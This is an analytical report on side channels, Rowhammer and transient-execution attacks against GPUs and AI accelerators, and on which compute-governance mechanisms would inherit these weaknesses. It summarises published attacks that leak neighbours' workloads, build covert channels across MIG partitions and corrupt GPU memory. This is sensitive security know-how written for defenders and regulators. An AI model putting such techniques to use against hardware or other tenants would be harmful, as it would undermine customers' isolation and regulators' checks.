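AI accelerators can leak information between programs through shared hardware, but nobody appears to have published a Spectre-type attack on a GPU. Most of the published leaks reveal what a neighbouring program is doing, such as which language model it is running or how long the model's answers are. These leaks are a problem for cloud customers, but a regulator would worry more about the accelerator's identity key, which no published software attack appears to have extracted.

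### Why accelerators predict less

A CPU guesses what a program will do next and runs ahead, because the program would otherwise wait hundreds of cycles for memory. A GPU usually has other work to do during that wait. NVIDIA's GPUs run threads, which are separate strands of a program, in groups of 32 called warps, and all the threads in a warp carry out the same instruction together (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026, *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*). A scheduler in each of the GPU's compute units (an H100 has 132) switches rapidly among many warps, so when one warp is waiting for data, another can run. Running ahead on a guess would therefore save a GPU much less time than it saves a CPU.

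Chips built only for neural networks, such as Google's TPUs, have even less to predict, because the size and order of a network's calculations are largely fixed before it runs. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) reviews such accelerators and finds that they generally follow a predetermined schedule without conditional branches. Some simple processors take longer to handle a positive number than a negative one at certain steps, so their timing reveals something about the data. A dedicated circuit can take the same number of cycles for both. An observer can therefore time a whole layer of the network, but would struggle to time a single calculation.

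A Spectre attack works by misleading the hardware's predictions, so it can't work on hardware that doesn't predict. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* describes transient-execution attacks as a category that emerged on CPUs and gives only CPU examples.

The lack of a published attack is weak evidence that GPUs are immune. No one demonstrated Rowhammer on a discrete GPU until 11 years after it became public, partly because NVIDIA discloses little about how its GPUs work.

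An accelerator also contains small, more conventional processors. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, identifies three RISC-V microcontrollers in NVIDIA's recent GPUs that handle start-up, management and security. The Spectre attacks that researchers reported on RISC-V chips in 2026 worked on designs that run instructions out of order. Small microcontrollers often run them strictly in order, which would rule out most such attacks, but NVIDIA has published few details about these three.

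### Leaks between programs on one GPU

Even without prediction, a program can time its own work to detect when another program has affected hardware they both use. Researchers often begin by building a covert channel, in which two programs cooperate to send messages past a barrier meant to isolate them. Spying through a side channel is harder because the victim program isn't designed to send the attacker anything.

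*LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes a leak that an attacker can exploit without measuring timing. A GPU's compute units have small, fast local memories, and many GPUs did not clear them between programs. Another user of the same GPU could read whatever was left, which was enough to listen in on a language model's responses. Earlier researchers had found similar leaks on NVIDIA's GPUs. LeftoverLocals is the most direct leak in this section, since the attacker reads the data itself. It should also be among the easiest to fix, because the GPU or its driver only has to clear the memory.

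Another leak comes from a defence against Rowhammer. GDDR6 memory can count how often programs activate rows in each bank. When the count reaches a limit, the memory refreshes the rows most at risk. At a higher limit, it blocks the whole bank until the count comes down. Any other program with data in that bank has to wait, and can measure the delay. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Not so Refreshing*, used these delays to identify other applications running on the same GeForce card. Their best F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, was 95%. They could also block banks on purpose, which slowed other programs by a factor of more than 4.8 on average.

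The same team tested a Jetson AGX Orin, a small module whose CPU and GPU share memory. A program on the GPU could recognise the websites and videos that the CPU was handling. The team did not test HBM, but the HBM3 standard includes the same defence.

Many cloud companies share a GPU among virtual machines by giving each a turn of a few milliseconds. Jin and colleagues studied this arrangement on NVIDIA's A10, which is commonly shared this way. Their attack used the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small cache of recent address translations. The TLB keeps its contents from one turn to the next, so an attacker can tell which parts of it the victim used in between. The attack identified web pages on another customer's virtual desktop with up to 91% accuracy. In the game Counter-Strike 2, it revealed opponents who should have been hidden.

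NVIDIA concluded in March 2025 that this was not a bug, although it told the researchers that newer GPUs would isolate their TLBs better.

### Leaks across MIG partitions

NVIDIA offers a stronger form of separation, called Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), on its larger data-centre GPUs. MIG splits one chip into up to seven partitions, each with its own compute units, cache and memory channels. Customers are supposed to be able to treat a partition like a whole GPU.

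Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) found in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* that MIG did not divide the last level of the TLB between partitions. Each partition has its own smaller TLBs that handle most translations, so programs seldom interfere with each other by accident. But a program can deliberately use the shared level heavily, and a program in another partition can detect the slowdown. On a commercial cloud, this produced a covert channel with about 99.8% accuracy, which still worked while one of the customers was training a neural network. In a preliminary test, the researchers also identified, without error, which of six machine-learning frameworks a neighbour was using.

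The researchers told NVIDIA in October 2022, and the company opened a ticket. *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024), which has a co-author at NVIDIA, treats the shared TLB as a performance problem, because programs in different partitions slow each other down. It proposes switching TLB entries between shared and unshared use as demand changes, which improved performance by 30.2% on average. Partitioning the TLB would be better for security, but might leave part of it idle.

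The H100 has a second generation of MIG, which NVIDIA designed to support confidential computing. Gu, Levine and colleagues, in *Behind Bars*, confirmed that a program in one partition cannot push data out of another partition's share of the main cache. But they found a leak through memory barriers, which make earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin. A barrier in one partition slows a certain type of read in all the others. The GPU also issues barriers whenever a program gives it a new piece of work, and each language model does this with its own timing pattern. From another partition, the researchers could tell which model was running and estimate how many tokens (pieces of text) it had read and written.

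AMD's MI300X has a similar partitioning feature. The team had no AMD GPU to test, but informed the company.

A third leak affects the GH200, which combines an Arm-based CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module. The GPU counts how often it reads each region of the CPU's memory. Once a count passes a threshold, the driver moves that data into the GPU's own memory. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports that all MIG partitions share the same limited pool of counters and wait for the same driver. By timing the movement of its own data, a program could identify a neighbour's language model with roughly 90% accuracy and estimate the length of a prompt to within about five tokens. It could also learn something about a customer who was using only the CPU.

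NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue. It said the leak was coarse and untrusted customers do not share NVLink. The researchers replied that their attack does not need a shared NVLink connection. NVIDIA is right that the leak is coarse, since it reveals a program's general behaviour and not its data. But the company has now declined to treat two of these leaks as security flaws. A regulator relying on the separation between programs would need to agree beforehand with the manufacturer on what counts as a failure.

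### Leaks between separate GPUs

Giving each customer a whole GPU removes the shared caches and TLBs, but GPUs in the same server still share links and host memory. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) was an early study of covert and side channels in multi-GPU systems. *NVBleed* (2025) examined two generations of Nvidia's NVLink and found that it leaks information in two ways, because traffic from one program delays traffic from another and counters on the link reveal how much data is passing. The researchers built two covert channels and three side-channel attacks, one of which worked between virtual machines. They suspect that other companies' links have similar weaknesses.

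*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack between GPUs that did not use NVLink. A program on one GPU timed its reads from its own area of the host's memory. Those reads took longer when a language model on another GPU was writing to host memory. The length of the slowdown tracked the length of the model's response almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Where a model gave short refusals and long answers, the program could also tell whether the model had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5%.

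The attack failed on about a third of newly started victim programs, and it could not detect a production system that wrote to host memory in short bursts. Placing the two customers on separate memory controllers nearly eliminated the signal.

The leak seems to come from the IOMMU, whose address lookups in host memory compete with other traffic. The signal disappeared when Song and colleagues turned the IOMMU off. An operator who follows NVIDIA's advice to turn it on against Rowhammer may therefore open this much smaller leak, though that is still a good trade for most operators. The refresh counters in GDDR6 likewise protect against one kind of attack but create a signal for another.

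Covert channels have the easiest results to compare:

| What the two programs share | Where researchers tested it | Bits per second | Time to send a gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refresh counters (Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2025) | GeForce cards | About 400,000 per memory bank | 6 hours |
| Last-level TLB (Zhang and colleagues) | Separate MIG partitions in a commercial cloud | 31,000 | 3 days |
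| Page-migration counters (Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2026) | Separate MIG partitions on a GH200 | 8,500 | 11 days |
| Host memory (Song and colleagues) | Separate GPUs in one machine | 20 | 13 years |

An owner can normally move data between their own programs without a covert channel. A covert channel would help only if a mechanism restricted which chips could communicate, as RAND's Fixed Set proposal would. Even the fastest channel in the table is far too slow for large-scale training, in which chips exchange gigabytes of data in seconds. The slowest could send a 256-bit key in 13 seconds, but the sending program would need to have the key already.

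### What GPU confidential computing protects

MIG protects customers from each other. Confidential computing is also supposed to protect them from whoever runs the host, so it is more relevant to a regulator guarding against the chip's owner.

The customer's software runs in a virtual machine inside the CPU's TEE. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* explains that the virtual machine encrypts sensitive data bound for the GPU and leaves it in an unprotected area of host memory. The GPU collects the data, checks it and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. Results go back the same way. Each direction and each type of traffic has its own keys, and an H100 uses dozens in total.

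The data is not encrypted inside the GPU's memory, because the compute units need to work on it. A firewall keeps the host out of the protected region, but it would not stop a fault that arises within the memory itself, as in Rowhammer. The design also does not aim to protect against physical attacks that probe the HBM, and it does not guarantee availability, so the host can stop the GPU at any time.

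The firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings and status. When the researchers scanned an H100's registers from the host, turning on confidential computing reduced the share of reads that returned a non-zero value from 7.94% to 0.02%. That still left 1,042 readable fields, and NVIDIA has not published what most of them do.

The researchers then followed six routes by which data travels between the CPU and the GPU. On one route, management commands were encrypted but most of the labels around them were not. A hostile host could see when commands were waiting or finished. It could also alter some labels, which might let it repeat, reorder or drop commands, but not rewrite them. Large memory transfers took longer than small ones, so a transfer's timing could reveal its size. The signal that the GPU had finished erasing memory for reuse was unprotected.

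None of this exposed a customer's data or a key, and the researchers describe the loss of integrity as partial. They reported everything to NVIDIA, and they recommend encrypting the labels as well and making timing less dependent on size. An owner controls the part of the machine where these weaknesses lie, so a designer using confidential computing against owners would have to take the weaknesses more seriously than a cloud provider might.

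The most important route for AI work is the one that CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, uses to send models, data and code to the GPU. The researchers could not determine how well it is protected because much of CUDA's source code is unreleased, and they call their account of it "reasoned speculation". The firmware on the GPU's security processors is also closed. NVIDIA's documents are inconsistent about which of these processors performs attestation, and outsiders cannot determine which processor does. The test machine had eight H100s, but its version of confidential computing supported only one at a time.

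Gu and colleagues could not check whether the leak through memory barriers also affects confidential workloads. NVIDIA's documentation allows a customer to use confidential computing inside a MIG partition, but the company had not yet released the necessary driver.

### The host CPU as a weak point

NVIDIA's confidential computing requires a CPU with its own TEE, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The virtual machine that this TEE protects holds the customer's code and data before the GPU receives them, and it can also configure the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* therefore concludes that anyone who compromises the virtual machine has effectively undermined the GPU's protection, and it cites a dozen studies of weaknesses in SEV and TDX.

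Other accelerators face the same difficulty when they work alongside a host processor. Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the host can potentially read the data it sends to the accelerator without attacking the accelerator itself. A TPU's lack of branch prediction does little to protect a secret that passes through a CPU that uses branch prediction heavily.

How much this matters for governance depends on what the host contributes. On a Blackwell system, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, a remote party checks two signed statements, one from the CPU covering the virtual machine and one from the GPU. The GPU releases its session keys only after the checks succeed.

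An owner who stole the CPU's attestation key, as researchers have done with SGX, could forge the CPU's statement but not the GPU's. The regulator would still have good evidence that a genuine GPU was running approved firmware, but it would no longer know what software was controlling that GPU, so it could not trust a log of the training run. A mechanism that needs only the GPU's signature, such as a location check, would be less exposed.

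### Workload leaks and identity keys

Lin and colleagues used GPUBreach to extract an application's keys from ordinary GPU memory. On the H100, only SEC2, one of the security processors, can read the chip's identity key.

When the GPU starts, it derives an attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. This key signs the attestation reports, and the identity key signs a certificate for it. Because the attestation key changes when the measured firmware does, a thief who copied only that key could impersonate the chip only as running the firmware that produced it, and a regulator could respond by requiring a firmware update. A stolen identity key would be much worse, because the thief could use it to certify false attestation keys for any firmware.

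No one appears to have published a software attack that extracts either key from an AI accelerator. The workload leaks reveal only when a neighbour was active, how much memory it touched or which part of a TLB it used. A key could leak this way only if an operation that used it left a trace in hardware the attacker can observe. If SEC2 does all its work in its own hardware, there may be no such trace.

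However, SEC2 is less isolated than a processor that did only attestation would be. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports that it accepts requests from ordinary user programs as well as from the driver, whereas the GPU System Processor deals only with the driver. Nothing published shows that these requests reveal anything about the keys, but the firmware is closed, so outsiders can't check how carefully it handles the requests.

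As with Spectre on CPUs, even a very slow leak could be enough to copy a key. Lee and colleagues note that a neural network contains far more data than a key, which helps explain why attackers usually settle for learning a model's general structure.

Most of these researchers also asked a different question from the regulator's. Jin, Song, Gu and their colleagues all studied an attacker with no special rights who wants to spy on another cloud customer. Such an attacker has little reason to want the GPU's identity key and lacks the owner's control over the machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* assumed a hostile host, but examined the traffic between the CPU and the GPU and did not try to extract keys from SEC2.

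## Which governance mechanisms would inherit these weaknesses?

Workload attestation is the most exposed of the proposed mechanisms, because its logging software would run inside the kind of CPU TEE that researchers have repeatedly broken. The embedded off-switch is the least exposed to Spectre and Rowhammer, because its circuits don't execute instructions speculatively or store anything in DRAM. The other mechanisms fall in between, but several published designs omit the details needed to rank them.

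A successful attack on one chip doesn't show that a governance mechanism on another chip would fail. The mechanism inherits the weakness only if all of the following are true:

1. It keeps a protected asset in a component of the kind that the attack affects.
2. Code chosen by the adversary shares that component.
3. Reading or altering the asset would change what the regulator believes or what the chip allows.

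### What counts as the same kind of component

Knowing that a card uses DRAM isn't enough to predict whether Rowhammer will work on it. Hu and colleagues found bit flips on almost every RTX A6000 they tested, but on none of the newer cards. Treating the weakness as specific to the RTX A6000 would be too narrow, because every new product would then look safe until someone broke it.

The physical cause of an attack is a better guide to which mechanisms are vulnerable. Rowhammer affects memory that stores bits as leaking charge, including GDDR and HBM. It doesn't affect fuses, fixed wiring or SRAM (the on-chip memory used for caches), which holds each bit in a small circuit and needs no refreshing. Spectre works only on processors that act on predictions and leave traces in something they share, such as a cache. Voltage and frequency faults can affect a wider range of mechanisms, because almost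 any digital circuit can go wrong if its signals arrive late.

This boundary marks where an attack is physically possible, including places where no one has made one work. The parts that chipmakers already sell are also largely untested for governance. O'Gara and colleagues list TEEs, usage meters, non-volatile memory and monotonic counters (which can only go up) among the components designed to resist other adversaries. They want researchers to test these parts again before anyone builds governance on them.

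### What the owner's code can reach

GPUHammer, by Lin and colleagues, notes that MIG and confidential computing keep different cloud tenants' data out of the same memory bank, which would block the paper's attack on another tenant's model. But an owner may be the machine's only tenant, and separating tenants doesn't separate the owner's programs from a counter or log that a regulator relies on. The designer would have to reserve memory for that counter or log.

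An asset's risk also depends on where it sits in memory, and can differ considerably between two assets on the same memory chip. Rowhammer mostly affects rows close to the ones a program activates. GPUBreach depended on page tables sitting among user data, and Lin and colleagues note that the attack could not have worked if the GPU had kept the page tables in a separate region. None of the governance proposals describes memory placement in this much detail.

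The owner also controls the driver, which, according to Lin and colleagues, can read and write any of the GPU's memory. If the driver can write to a counter, the owner can change it without using Rowhammer.

Rowhammer would let an owner tamper with more memory only where the hardware closes memory to the host, as NVIDIA's confidential computing does with part of the GPU's memory. NVIDIA introduced that mode with the H100, and researchers have flipped bits only on older Ampere workstation and consumer cards, which don't have it. So no published Rowhammer result covers the case a regulator would care about most, which is accelerator memory closed to the machine's owner.

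### Which changes would matter

An attack that reads an asset matters only if the asset is secret. A chip's owner gains nothing from reading a licence issuer's public key, and may already be entitled to see the chip's usage count.

How much an alteration matters depends largely on whether the data is checked afterwards. A changed licence fails its signature check, and a changed memory snapshot no longer matches its hash. When the Plundervolt team corrupted SGX reports, the reports failed attestation, which is the safe outcome. But any number could be a valid running count, so a wrong value looks the same as a right one unless the designer adds a way to check it.

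FlexHEG's sampled data meets the first two conditions but probably not the third. It sits in DRAM that the owner's programs use, but those programs wrote the data, so the owner would gain little from another way to alter it. Stray bit flips might do more harm to an honest developer, whose results would no longer match those the guarantee processor recomputes.

### The evidence by location

| Where the asset sits | What researchers have shown, and on what | What they have not shown | Governance assets there |
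|---|---|---|---|
| Host CPU, inside a TEE | Software-only theft of attestation keys from Intel SGX (2018 and 2020); software attacks on virtual machines under AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX (2023 to 2026) | Theft of an attestation key in the later attacks; any attack on governance software | Workload attestation: logging software, its record and the session key |
| Accelerator memory | Rowhammer on GDDR6 in NVIDIA's Ampere cards, on one of them with ECC on; changes to code after it had loaded | A bit flip in an accelerator's HBM, or in memory closed to the host | FlexHEG: sampled data. Any design that keeps counts, logs or rules in DRAM |
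| Firmware on a management processor | No direct result in the GPU Rowhammer papers, which reached page tables, other programs and the host | Whether Spectre or Rowhammer could reach the firmware or its data | Location checks: the code that replies. Metering with existing counters. Offline licensing, firmware version |
| Separate security processor with its own memory | Indirect results only: data leaks between CPU cores, and voltage faults in a phone's TEE | Software-only theft of an AI accelerator's identity key | Identity keys. Offline licensing, security-module version. FlexHEG: rules, signing key and list of signers. Encrypted links: private keys |
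| Fixed circuits | Wrong results on three NVIDIA GPUs from software control of voltage and frequency | A fault in a licence check; nobody has built the proposed circuits | Embedded off-switch: public key and usage allowance |

Ordinary host software isn't in the table because an administrator can simply change it. Workload attestation inside a CPU TEE meets all three conditions. The log sits in a component that researchers have attacked many times, the owner's software runs on the same processor, and a false log would mislead the regulator about the history of the training run. Ansari considers TDX more relevant to governance than SGX because it could in principle protect a whole training virtual machine, but he treats SGX's record as a warning about how hard such protection is to get right. The evidence is strong for this subject, but it comes from attacks on other software.

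The case is weaker for management processors, which are attractive places for governance code because of their broad access to the GPU. Petrie and Aarne report that each NVIDIA GPU has between 10 and 40 small RISC-V cores, and quote a description of the GPU System Processor as having "full access to everything in the GPU". NVIDIA appears to have formally verified the security logic on these cores, meaning it proved mathematically that the code meets its specification. Such a proof normally assumes that memory returns whatever the code last wrote to it, and Rowhammer violates that assumption. Where the firmware stores its working data may therefore matter as much as the quality of its code. The evidence in the table's second row applies if the data is in the accelerator's DRAM, but Rowhammer doesn't apply to data that stays in on-chip SRAM.

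The off-switch, by contrast, has a reassuring physical basis, but nobody has tested it. The main version keeps no secrets on the chip, so a Spectre-type attack would have nothing to read. Of the software-initiated attacks in earlier sections, only voltage faults could plausibly affect its circuits. Petrie proposes detectors that would reset a block's allowance when such a fault occurs. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block will be enough once designers add fault detectors and side-channel protection, judging by what these features require in smartcards and payment terminals.

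A few important assets are not on the chip. The licence issuer keeps the private key that signs licences, and the chip owner's code would not normally run on the issuer's machines. A landmark server for location checks would share hardware with strangers if it ran in a public cloud, but it mainly needs a correct clock, which a transient-execution attack can't change.

### How separate is the guarantee processor?

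FlexHEG's rules and signing key are in the fourth row because Petrie and Aarne describe a separate, auditable processor. They leave some choices open, and those choices could move FlexHEG to a different row.

The guarantee processor's vulnerability depends partly on what code it runs. To check a workload, it needs a description of each operation the developer declares. Petrie and Aarne suggest either a library of predefined operations or descriptions that developers write in a general-purpose language such as C, and they warn that the second option needs care. A library would limit the processor to code the regulator trusts, whereas developers' own code might put an adversary's instructions on the same processor as the signing key, which is the arrangement that Spectre exploits. A designer could avoid this by checking the descriptions on a processor that doesn't hold the key.

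The processor also has to be fairly powerful to recompute the accelerator's results, whereas a security chip that only stores keys and signs messages can be much simpler. Faster processors tend to have caches and external memory, and many use prediction. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model could review the workload logs, either on separate secure hardware or on the accelerator under inspection. On the accelerator, the model's weights and conclusions would share memory with the owner's data.

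Even the size of the cluster could affect exposure to Rowhammer. For 10,000 chips, FlexHEG's list of operation counts would be about 300 kilobytes, which might fit in on-chip memory. For a million chips, the list would be a hundred times as long, and a designer might well put it in DRAM. The risk would be lower if only the guarantee processor used that DRAM, because the owner's programs couldn't access it directly.

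### Designs that are too vague to place

Metering with existing counters is hard to classify because the count passes through both circuits and firmware. A licence could last for months, and the chip will probably restart in that time, so the total has to be stored somewhere while the power is off. The public proposals don't settle where. If firmware keeps the total in ordinary storage that the owner controls, the counter's circuitry offers little protection.

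Offline licensing has a similar gap. O'Gara and colleagues consider secure non-volatile memory essential for storing the chip's identity number and the issuer's public key, but they list its security among the open research questions. The table therefore shows where these assets should be stored, but not how well a real chip would protect them.

A limit on how many chips can work together is the hardest mechanism to classify. O'Gara and colleagues describe a cap that a regulator could raise or lower, but leave open which component would enforce it. Cluster-management software would be the easiest option if the owner cooperated, though they doubt that it could enforce a restriction securely. The other candidates are firmware in the accelerators, firmware in the network switches, and encryption of all traffic between chips. Depending on the choice, the cap could be enforced by software that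 any administrator can edit or by a processor that no published attack has reached.

Offline licensing also appears twice in the table, once for CNAS's security module and once for Petrie's earlier firmware design. The two versions do the same job for a regulator, but little can be inferred about one from evidence about the other. A law that required "offline licensing" without specifying the hardware would allow both.

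### One false counter or one stolen key

Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips for a training run, and each chip does the same amount of work and reports its own total to the regulator. If one count wrongly reads zero, the sum falls by 0.01%. A count can't go below zero, so this is the most that one false count could hide. A count could be too high by much more, but that would hurt the developer.

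An error of this size would almost never affect a decision. In a run of 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations, 5% above the EU's threshold, each chip's share is 1.05 × 10²¹, so 477 counts would have to read zero before the total fell below 10²⁵. A regulator can therefore tolerate a few faulty counters, but not a fault that affects many of them in the same direction.

Now suppose that all 10,000 chips sign their reports with the same key. If someone copies that key, they can sign a report in the name of any chip. All the reports may still be true, but the regulator can no longer tell from the signatures which ones are genuine.

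If every chip has its own key, as on the H100, one stolen key affects one report, and the damage is back to 0.01%. A key shared by every chip is the worst case, though SGX's group signatures came close. Licensing schemes also have widely shared secrets, which the issuer holds. Petrie warns that anyone who stole the issuer's key could produce unlimited licences and bypass the off-switch completely, and suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. With ten batches of 1,000, one stolen key would unlock 1,000 chips instead of 10,000.

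The damage from a leaked secret depends on how many reports or chips rely on it. Copying a key leaves the original in place, so the chip may show no sign that it was copied.

The damage from altered data usually grows one chip at a time. With Rowhammer, for example, the weak cells differ from card to card. Petrie and Aarne similarly write that stealing sensitive data might take only one compromised device, while escaping a licensing scheme might take thousands or millions. But a software method could still spread quickly if it worked on every chip of the same design, so giving each chip its own counter and key protects better against isolated failures than against repeatable ones.

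Altered counts can also contradict other evidence. Petrie and Aarne recommend comparing several sources, such as performance counters, network traffic and power use, because an owner would then have to falsify all of them consistently. But Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training, and a cross-check with unknown error rates can't be relied on to reveal a shortfall of a few per cent.

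FlexHEG's running count is partly protected against errors because each receiver compares its stored figure for a source with the incoming one and keeps the higher. If one receiver's copy becomes too low, the next message from the source corrects it. The rule doesn't help if the source's own count is wrong, because every copy will be wrong too. If a copy becomes too high, the error spreads to every chip that receives it and the rule prevents it from being corrected, so an honest developer might have to explain operations that never happened.

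O'Gara and colleagues warn that, under a limit on cluster size, a small number of compromised devices could connect clusters that were supposed to be separate. The limit would then fail for every chip in both clusters, even though nearly all of them were working correctly. With the off-switch, by contrast, a wrong value in one check would unlock very little, because a single chip contains thousands of separate checks.

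### From workstation cards to data-centre chips

Sceptics can fairly object that large training runs mostly use accelerators with HBM, while every Rowhammer bit flip that a program has so far caused in a discrete GPU's memory was in GDDR6. In the GPUHammer paper, Lin and colleagues call HBM's architecture "fundamentally different" and suggest that the HBM-based A100 may be harder to disturb or may have a defence that their method couldn't get past. Some Blackwell GPUs can also replace a whole memory channel after repeated faults. Lin and colleagues expect this to slow down an attack that relies on detected errors, but not prevent it.

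Laboratory tests show that HBM2 memory is susceptible to Rowhammer and related effects. *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (2023) examined six HBM2 chips on FPGA boards for Rowhammer and for RowPress, a related effect caused by keeping a row open for longer. The chips differed in their error rates and in the number of activations needed to cause the first Rowhammer bit flip. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) tested four HBM2 chips for a disturbance that travels along columns of cells, so it can reach beyond the neighbouring rows. Over periods of one to four seconds, the disturbance caused 1.6 to 2.4 times as many bit flips as leaving the memory idle without refreshing it.

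Neither study shows that a program could do this on an accelerator. Memory in normal use refreshes its cells many times a second, which makes errors much less likely than in the *ColumnDisturb* test. The sceptics are right that HBM accelerators have no demonstrated weakness, but the laboratory results count against the stronger claim that Rowhammer is a problem only for other types of memory.

People who expect attacks on HBM accelerators to succeed eventually can point to a long record of defences that researchers later defeated, including DDR4's protection against Rowhammer, Intel's fixes for SGX, and ECC on GPUs. The A6000 did not change between the first GPU attack and GPUThor, but Lin and colleagues had learned more about how the GPU handles memory requests and when its memory applies its defences. They also note that Hu and colleagues had already tried an approach of the same general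 type on that card and got their best results with a simpler one. A capable team can evidently test a method, find little, and still underestimate how vulnerable the card is.

This record probably makes the trend look more reliable than it is, because failed attacks are seldom published. Even among published results, some haven't carried over to newer hardware, including GPUThor's on GDDR6 and one of the flaws in TDX. A bit flip in HBM would meet only part of the first condition, since it would still be unclear whether that memory held any asset a regulator relies on.

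The clean results on HBM cover only two Ampere models, and the results from workstation cards are only indirect, so the evidence doesn't yet support a policy that assumes HBM is either safe or broken. For now, it makes sense to treat the security of assets in HBM as unproven and to give more weight to whether they need to be stored there.

The time between discoveries also matters, because a mechanism has to work for as long as the chip is in use. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI accelerators stay in use for around three years, and see this as an advantage for the defender because each new generation can fix the flaws of the last. Lin and colleagues reported the first bit flips on an A6000 to NVIDIA in January 2025, when turning on ECC was an effective defence. They reported a way past ECC in April 2026. A card bought at the time of the first report would have been less than halfway through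 its three years of use.

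## Which design choices reduce the exposure, and at what cost?

The most useful change would be to keep a mechanism's keys, counters and rules in a small security processor with its own on-chip memory. Spectre-type attacks could then not leak them through a shared cache, and Rowhammer could not corrupt them in DRAM. Such a processor takes up very little of a chip. Protecting all of an accelerator's DRAM would add more overhead, and there are no published measurements of the overhead of the strongest memory defences on a GPU.

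### A separate security processor

OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source roots of trust, so anyone can examine how they keep secrets apart from other software. OpenTitan is a complete chip on a circuit board, while Caliptra is a block that chipmakers build into a larger chip, such as a CPU or an accelerator.

Caliptra has its own RISC-V microcontroller, memory, cryptographic circuits and key vault. Fuses hold an encrypted random secret. According to the specification from the CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group that maintains the design, the hardware decrypts this secret only when the chip powers on, derives the identity key from it, and then erases the secret. Even Caliptra's own start-up code gets only a "handle", which lets it direct the hardware to use the key but not read the key itself. The rest of the chip sends requests through a mailbox and receives signatures in return.

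Caliptra's design suits a regulator's needs better than most. For the most valuable secrets, its specification assumes an attacker who controls all the replaceable software on the chip, including Caliptra's own firmware. It also covers attackers who trigger sensitive operations and measure how long they take. The specification strongly recommends protection against physical attacks but doesn't require it, and leaves the implementation to each chipmaker.

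The block occupies about a quarter of a square millimetre. It starts in less than 200 milliseconds and then mostly sits idle, so it does not noticeably slow the main chip.

OpenTitan has had more public testing. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* announced in March 2026 that the chip was on sale in Chromebooks and would reach Google's data centres later in the year. More than 40,000 tests run on the design every night. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, from the German laboratory Fraunhofer AISEC, describes attacks on the chip with lasers, electromagnetic pulses and side-channel measurements. The laboratory reports that this work led to several hardening measures for future versions. Its public summaries don't list the weaknesses it found, so outsiders can't judge how serious they were.

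NVIDIA's GPUs have dedicated security processors, but their firmware is closed, and one of them, SEC2, also takes requests from user programs. No company appears to have publicly named an AI accelerator that contains Caliptra. The CHIPS Alliance lists Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA and AMD as partners, and according to the specification, Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips and AMD in its server chips. However, ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks*, an undated market analysis, found that no vendor had yet announced a specific product line with Caliptra.

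### Constant timing and separate keys

An attacker who shares no cache with a security processor can still time its replies. Suppose a program checks a secret 16-byte code one byte at a time and stops at the first wrong byte. The check takes slightly longer for each correct byte before that point, so an attacker could find each byte in at most 256 tries, or the whole code in at most 4,096. Without the timing difference, the attacker could need up to 2¹²⁸ tries.

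Constant-time code prevents this by always comparing all 16 bytes. More generally, its branches, memory addresses and running time don't depend on the secret. It protects against attacks that measure cache timing or reply times, but not against Spectre. A security processor without prediction would protect against Spectre too.

Code whose timing doesn't depend on secret data does some unnecessary work, which hardly matters for a processor that signs an occasional report. It is harder to be sure that the hardware's timing doesn't depend on the data either, since some processors take longer to multiply certain numbers. *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware* (2023) discusses ways to prove this about a circuit. *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures* (2023) provides such a proof for one small design, covering every program that could run on it.

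Giving each chip its own key limits the damage if one leaks. In Caliptra, each chip can generate its own 512-bit random secret in the factory and store it, encrypted, in fuses. However, a whole class of chips shares the key that decrypts these secrets. An attacker who learned that key would still have to read each chip's fuses, but would not have to break the encryption.

Nobody can replace the identity key after manufacture, but a buyer can program more random data into the fuses. This gives the chip a new identity that someone with only the factory secret cannot derive. A cloud company might do this to guard against theft in the supply chain. If the buyer is the adversary, the regulator would want someone else to program and register the new identity before delivery.

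### Counting activations in DRAM

Target Row Refresh can follow only a few rows at once, typically 4 to 28 per bank according to Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Loaded Dice*. Per-row activation counting (PRAC) gives every row its own counter:

1. Each time the memory activates a row, it adds one to that row's counter.
2. When a counter reaches a set limit, the memory sends an alert to the processor's memory controller.
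3. The controller pauses normal requests for 350 nanoseconds or more while the memory refreshes the neighbouring rows.

When memory counts the activations of every row, an attacker can't use decoy rows to hide the one being hammered. Researchers have designed versions of this defense that would protect even memory in which fewer than 100 activations can flip a bit.

PRAC needs time to update its counters, so the minimum wait between closing one row and opening another in the same bank rises from 16 to 36 nanoseconds. Woo and colleagues simulated an average slowdown of 14% with fast DDR5 memory and 2.2% with the slowest memory they tried. *Per-Row Activation Counting on Real Hardware* (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured an average slowdown of 1.06% and a maximum of 3.28% on Intel desktop computers set to PRAC's timings.

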